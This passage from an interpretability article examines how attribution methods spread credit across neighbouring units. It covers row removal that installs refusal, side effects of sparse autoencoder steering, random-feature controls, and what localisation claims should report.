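| Adult | 1% | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Medical | 10% | 0.77 | 0.003 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.56 | 0.005 |

The choice of rows matters, not just the choice of layers. The medical and legal results show large differences but are less useful, because models with this many rows missing could no longer solve school mathematics problems. Even the hate and crime edits lowered accuracy on those problems by 22 to 34 percentage points and made the model refuse many more harmless requests on a harder test.

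Random rows from the same layer are also a weak baseline for detecting leakage. Most of them probably have nothing to do with refusal, so showing that an attributed row matters more than they do doesn't show that it matters more than its nearest neighbour. Testing that would require replacing the attributed rows with their nearest neighbours, by direction or co-occurrence, and measuring refusal again.

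### Several locations for one behaviour

Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation both found rows whose removal caused refusal, but they mostly found different rows. Only about 6% to 11% of the rows in each method's top 1% were also in the other's, compared with about 1% for two random lists of the same size. Which method worked better depended on the model.

The experiment by Eswar and colleagues supports the claim that there are many ways to install refusal by removing rows. Their conclusion is slightly broader, that refusal is in a redundant subspace where many sets of rows are enough to produce it. But the rows they removed had promoted compliance, and they didn't test which rows are necessary when an unedited model refuses. As with truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, producing a behaviour by changing a set of units doesn't show that those units normally produce it.

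Neither list should therefore be called "the" location of refusal, and their small overlap does not prove that one of them is leakage. In the network y = min(1, a + b), one method might name a and another b, and each would have found a unit that is enough by itself. A list can also contain idle rows without losing its effect, as a circuit can contain idle connections without losing faithfulness. To look for idle rows, someone could restore rows a few at a time and check whether refusal falls.

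### Steering one feature

Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature adds a multiple of its direction to the activations, so it also changes the readings of features that overlap with it. f1 and f2 from the earlier example have an overlap of 0.8, so adding 5 × f1 raises the reading of f2 by 4. Any later component that reads along f2 will respond, even though the experimenter meant to change only f1.

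Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, tested whether this happens between features with unrelated meanings. They used autoencoders for GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, and judged how similar two features' meanings were from short written descriptions. They then steered the model with features whose descriptions were unrelated to a target feature's, and measured whether the model's next-word predictions moved towards the words that most strongly activate the target.

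The predictions moved towards those words, and moved further when the two directions overlapped more. The relationship remained after Gong and colleagues adjusted for similarity of meaning. The effects were much smaller in GPT-2 small than in Pythia-70M. The researchers tuned the strength of each intervention, so the results don't show how large the side effects would be at a strength chosen for some other purpose. But they show that a feature's description is a poor guide to what else will change. An experimenter who steers with a feature and sees the expected behaviour can't be sure that this feature, rather than one it overlaps with, is responsible.

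*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (June 2026) tried to predict such side effects before steering, for 300 features in each of four models. It used two measures. The first, stability, was how consistently steering changed the output in the same direction across contexts. The second was the number of later features that steering disturbed, divided by the size of its effect on the output. The researcher trained a simple linear model to predict both measures from statistics such as a feature's overlap with other features, then tested the predictions by steering with features left out of the training.

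| Model | Stability: predicted clean | Stability: predicted messy | Side effects: predicted clean | Side effects: predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The predictions reduced side effects by about a quarter in Llama and 13% in GPT-2 small. The reduction in Gemma was only 4%, and the one in Pythia could be due to chance. Stability improved reliably only in GPT-2 small and Pythia.

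The best single predictor of side effects differed between models. In GPT-2 small it was how much a feature's direction overlapped with those of its nearest neighbours, with a correlation of 0.47. In Pythia and Llama it was how strongly the direction affected the model's output scores. For measuring leakage, overlap between directions is therefore a sensible measure of distance in some models, but it may miss much of the spread in others. Anyone who uses it should first check that it predicts side effects in the model they are studying.

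### Selected features and random ones

Changing almost any active feature will change the output a little, so a measured effect means little without a comparison. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues published such a comparison in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (October 2026). They looked for features that predict when two Gemma 3 models will answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. They selected 55 from more than 81,000 candidates, after excluding those that mainly tracked the answer letter, the prompt's format or similar artifacts. They then changed one feature at a time and measured the absolute change in the gap between the right answer's score and the highest-scoring wrong answer's. As controls, they used randomly chosen features that were active on the same test data.

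| Where they changed the feature | Selected features | Random active features |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.158 | 0.135 |
| Answer options | 0.216 | 0.159 |
| Question and options together | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Final token of the prompt | 0.154 | 0.237 |

For the question and options together, random features had 78% of the effect of selected ones. Without this control, a reader could easily have taken the whole 0.187 effect as evidence that the selected features influence errors. At the final token, random features had the larger effect. After Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for the size of the intervention and its context, the selected features had a clearly larger effect than random ones only at the answer options.

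Changing the selected features at the question and options also didn't reduce errors, since it corrected 35 wrong answers but made 36 right answers wrong. The features have some influence on which answer the model gives, but the experiment doesn't show that the model's mistakes come from them.

### Regions, groups and single units

Leakage affects some claims about location much more than others. Networks A and B from the first section had the same attribution scores, which were zero outside units 2 to 4. Those scores correctly place the behaviour within that range in both networks, but they can't distinguish A, where only unit 3 contributes, from B, where all three units do.

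| Claim | True in A? | True in B? |
|---|---|---|
| All the contributing units are among units 2 to 4 | yes | yes |
| Units 2 to 4 are enough to produce the output | yes | yes |
| Unit 3 is enough by itself | yes | no |
| Unit 2 contributes | no | yes |

Someone who knows that the method moves credit by at most one position can make the first two claims without knowing which network produced the scores, as long as positive and negative contributions don't cancel. The last two claims require intervening on single units. "The middle MLP layers matter for recalling this fact" is therefore easier to defend than "layer 16 recalls it", and "removing these rows installs refusal" is safer than "refusal is in these rows".

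A claim that a behaviour sits in a region is reliable only if the region is larger than the distance over which the method spreads credit. Grad-CAM can credit the opposite corner of an image, so even a wide border around its peak may not contain the responsible position. Even if a group is enough to produce a behaviour, some of its members may contribute nothing and another group may also be enough, as the two lists of refusal rows show.

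### What a localisation claim should report

Eswar and colleagues recommend reporting whether the chosen units are sufficient, whether matched controls fail, how much the intervention damages other abilities, and whether the result holds in other models. These are good requirements, but a list of units could meet them and still include many idle neighbours. For a claim about location, researchers should also report four things:

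1. **Exact patching of the top units and their neighbours.** Attribution patching is good enough for choosing candidates, but its errors can be largest for the most important units. Patching the ten highest-scoring units and two neighbours of each takes at most 30 extra runs per prompt, or 60 in both directions. The report should say what "neighbour" means, for example the adjacent layers or the features with the most similar directions.
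2. **Matched random controls.** The control units should come from the same layers and have similar activity, and the interventions on them should be equally large. There should also be enough controls. If the chosen set were no better than a random one, it would still beat three random sets a quarter of the time, but it would beat 19 only one time in 20.
3. **A group score.** The report should give the effect of patching a unit together with its neighbours, next to the sum of their single effects, so that readers can see whether the units interact.
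4. **The size of the region the method can resolve.** Researchers can measure this with a known cause, such as a planted circuit or a column of the resolution matrix. If the highest score falls within two layers of the correct one in 95 of 100 such tests, the method can support a claim about a region of five layers. Exact patching might narrow this down, but a sharp peak on the original map can't.

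The numbers in this example are invented. A report on the Eiffel Tower prompt might then say that patching the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 together restores 0.8 of the preference for "Paris", that the best of 19 matched sets restores 0.2, and that no single layer restores more than 0.3. A reader could tell that the five layers matter as a group and that nobody has yet shown which of them recalls the fact.
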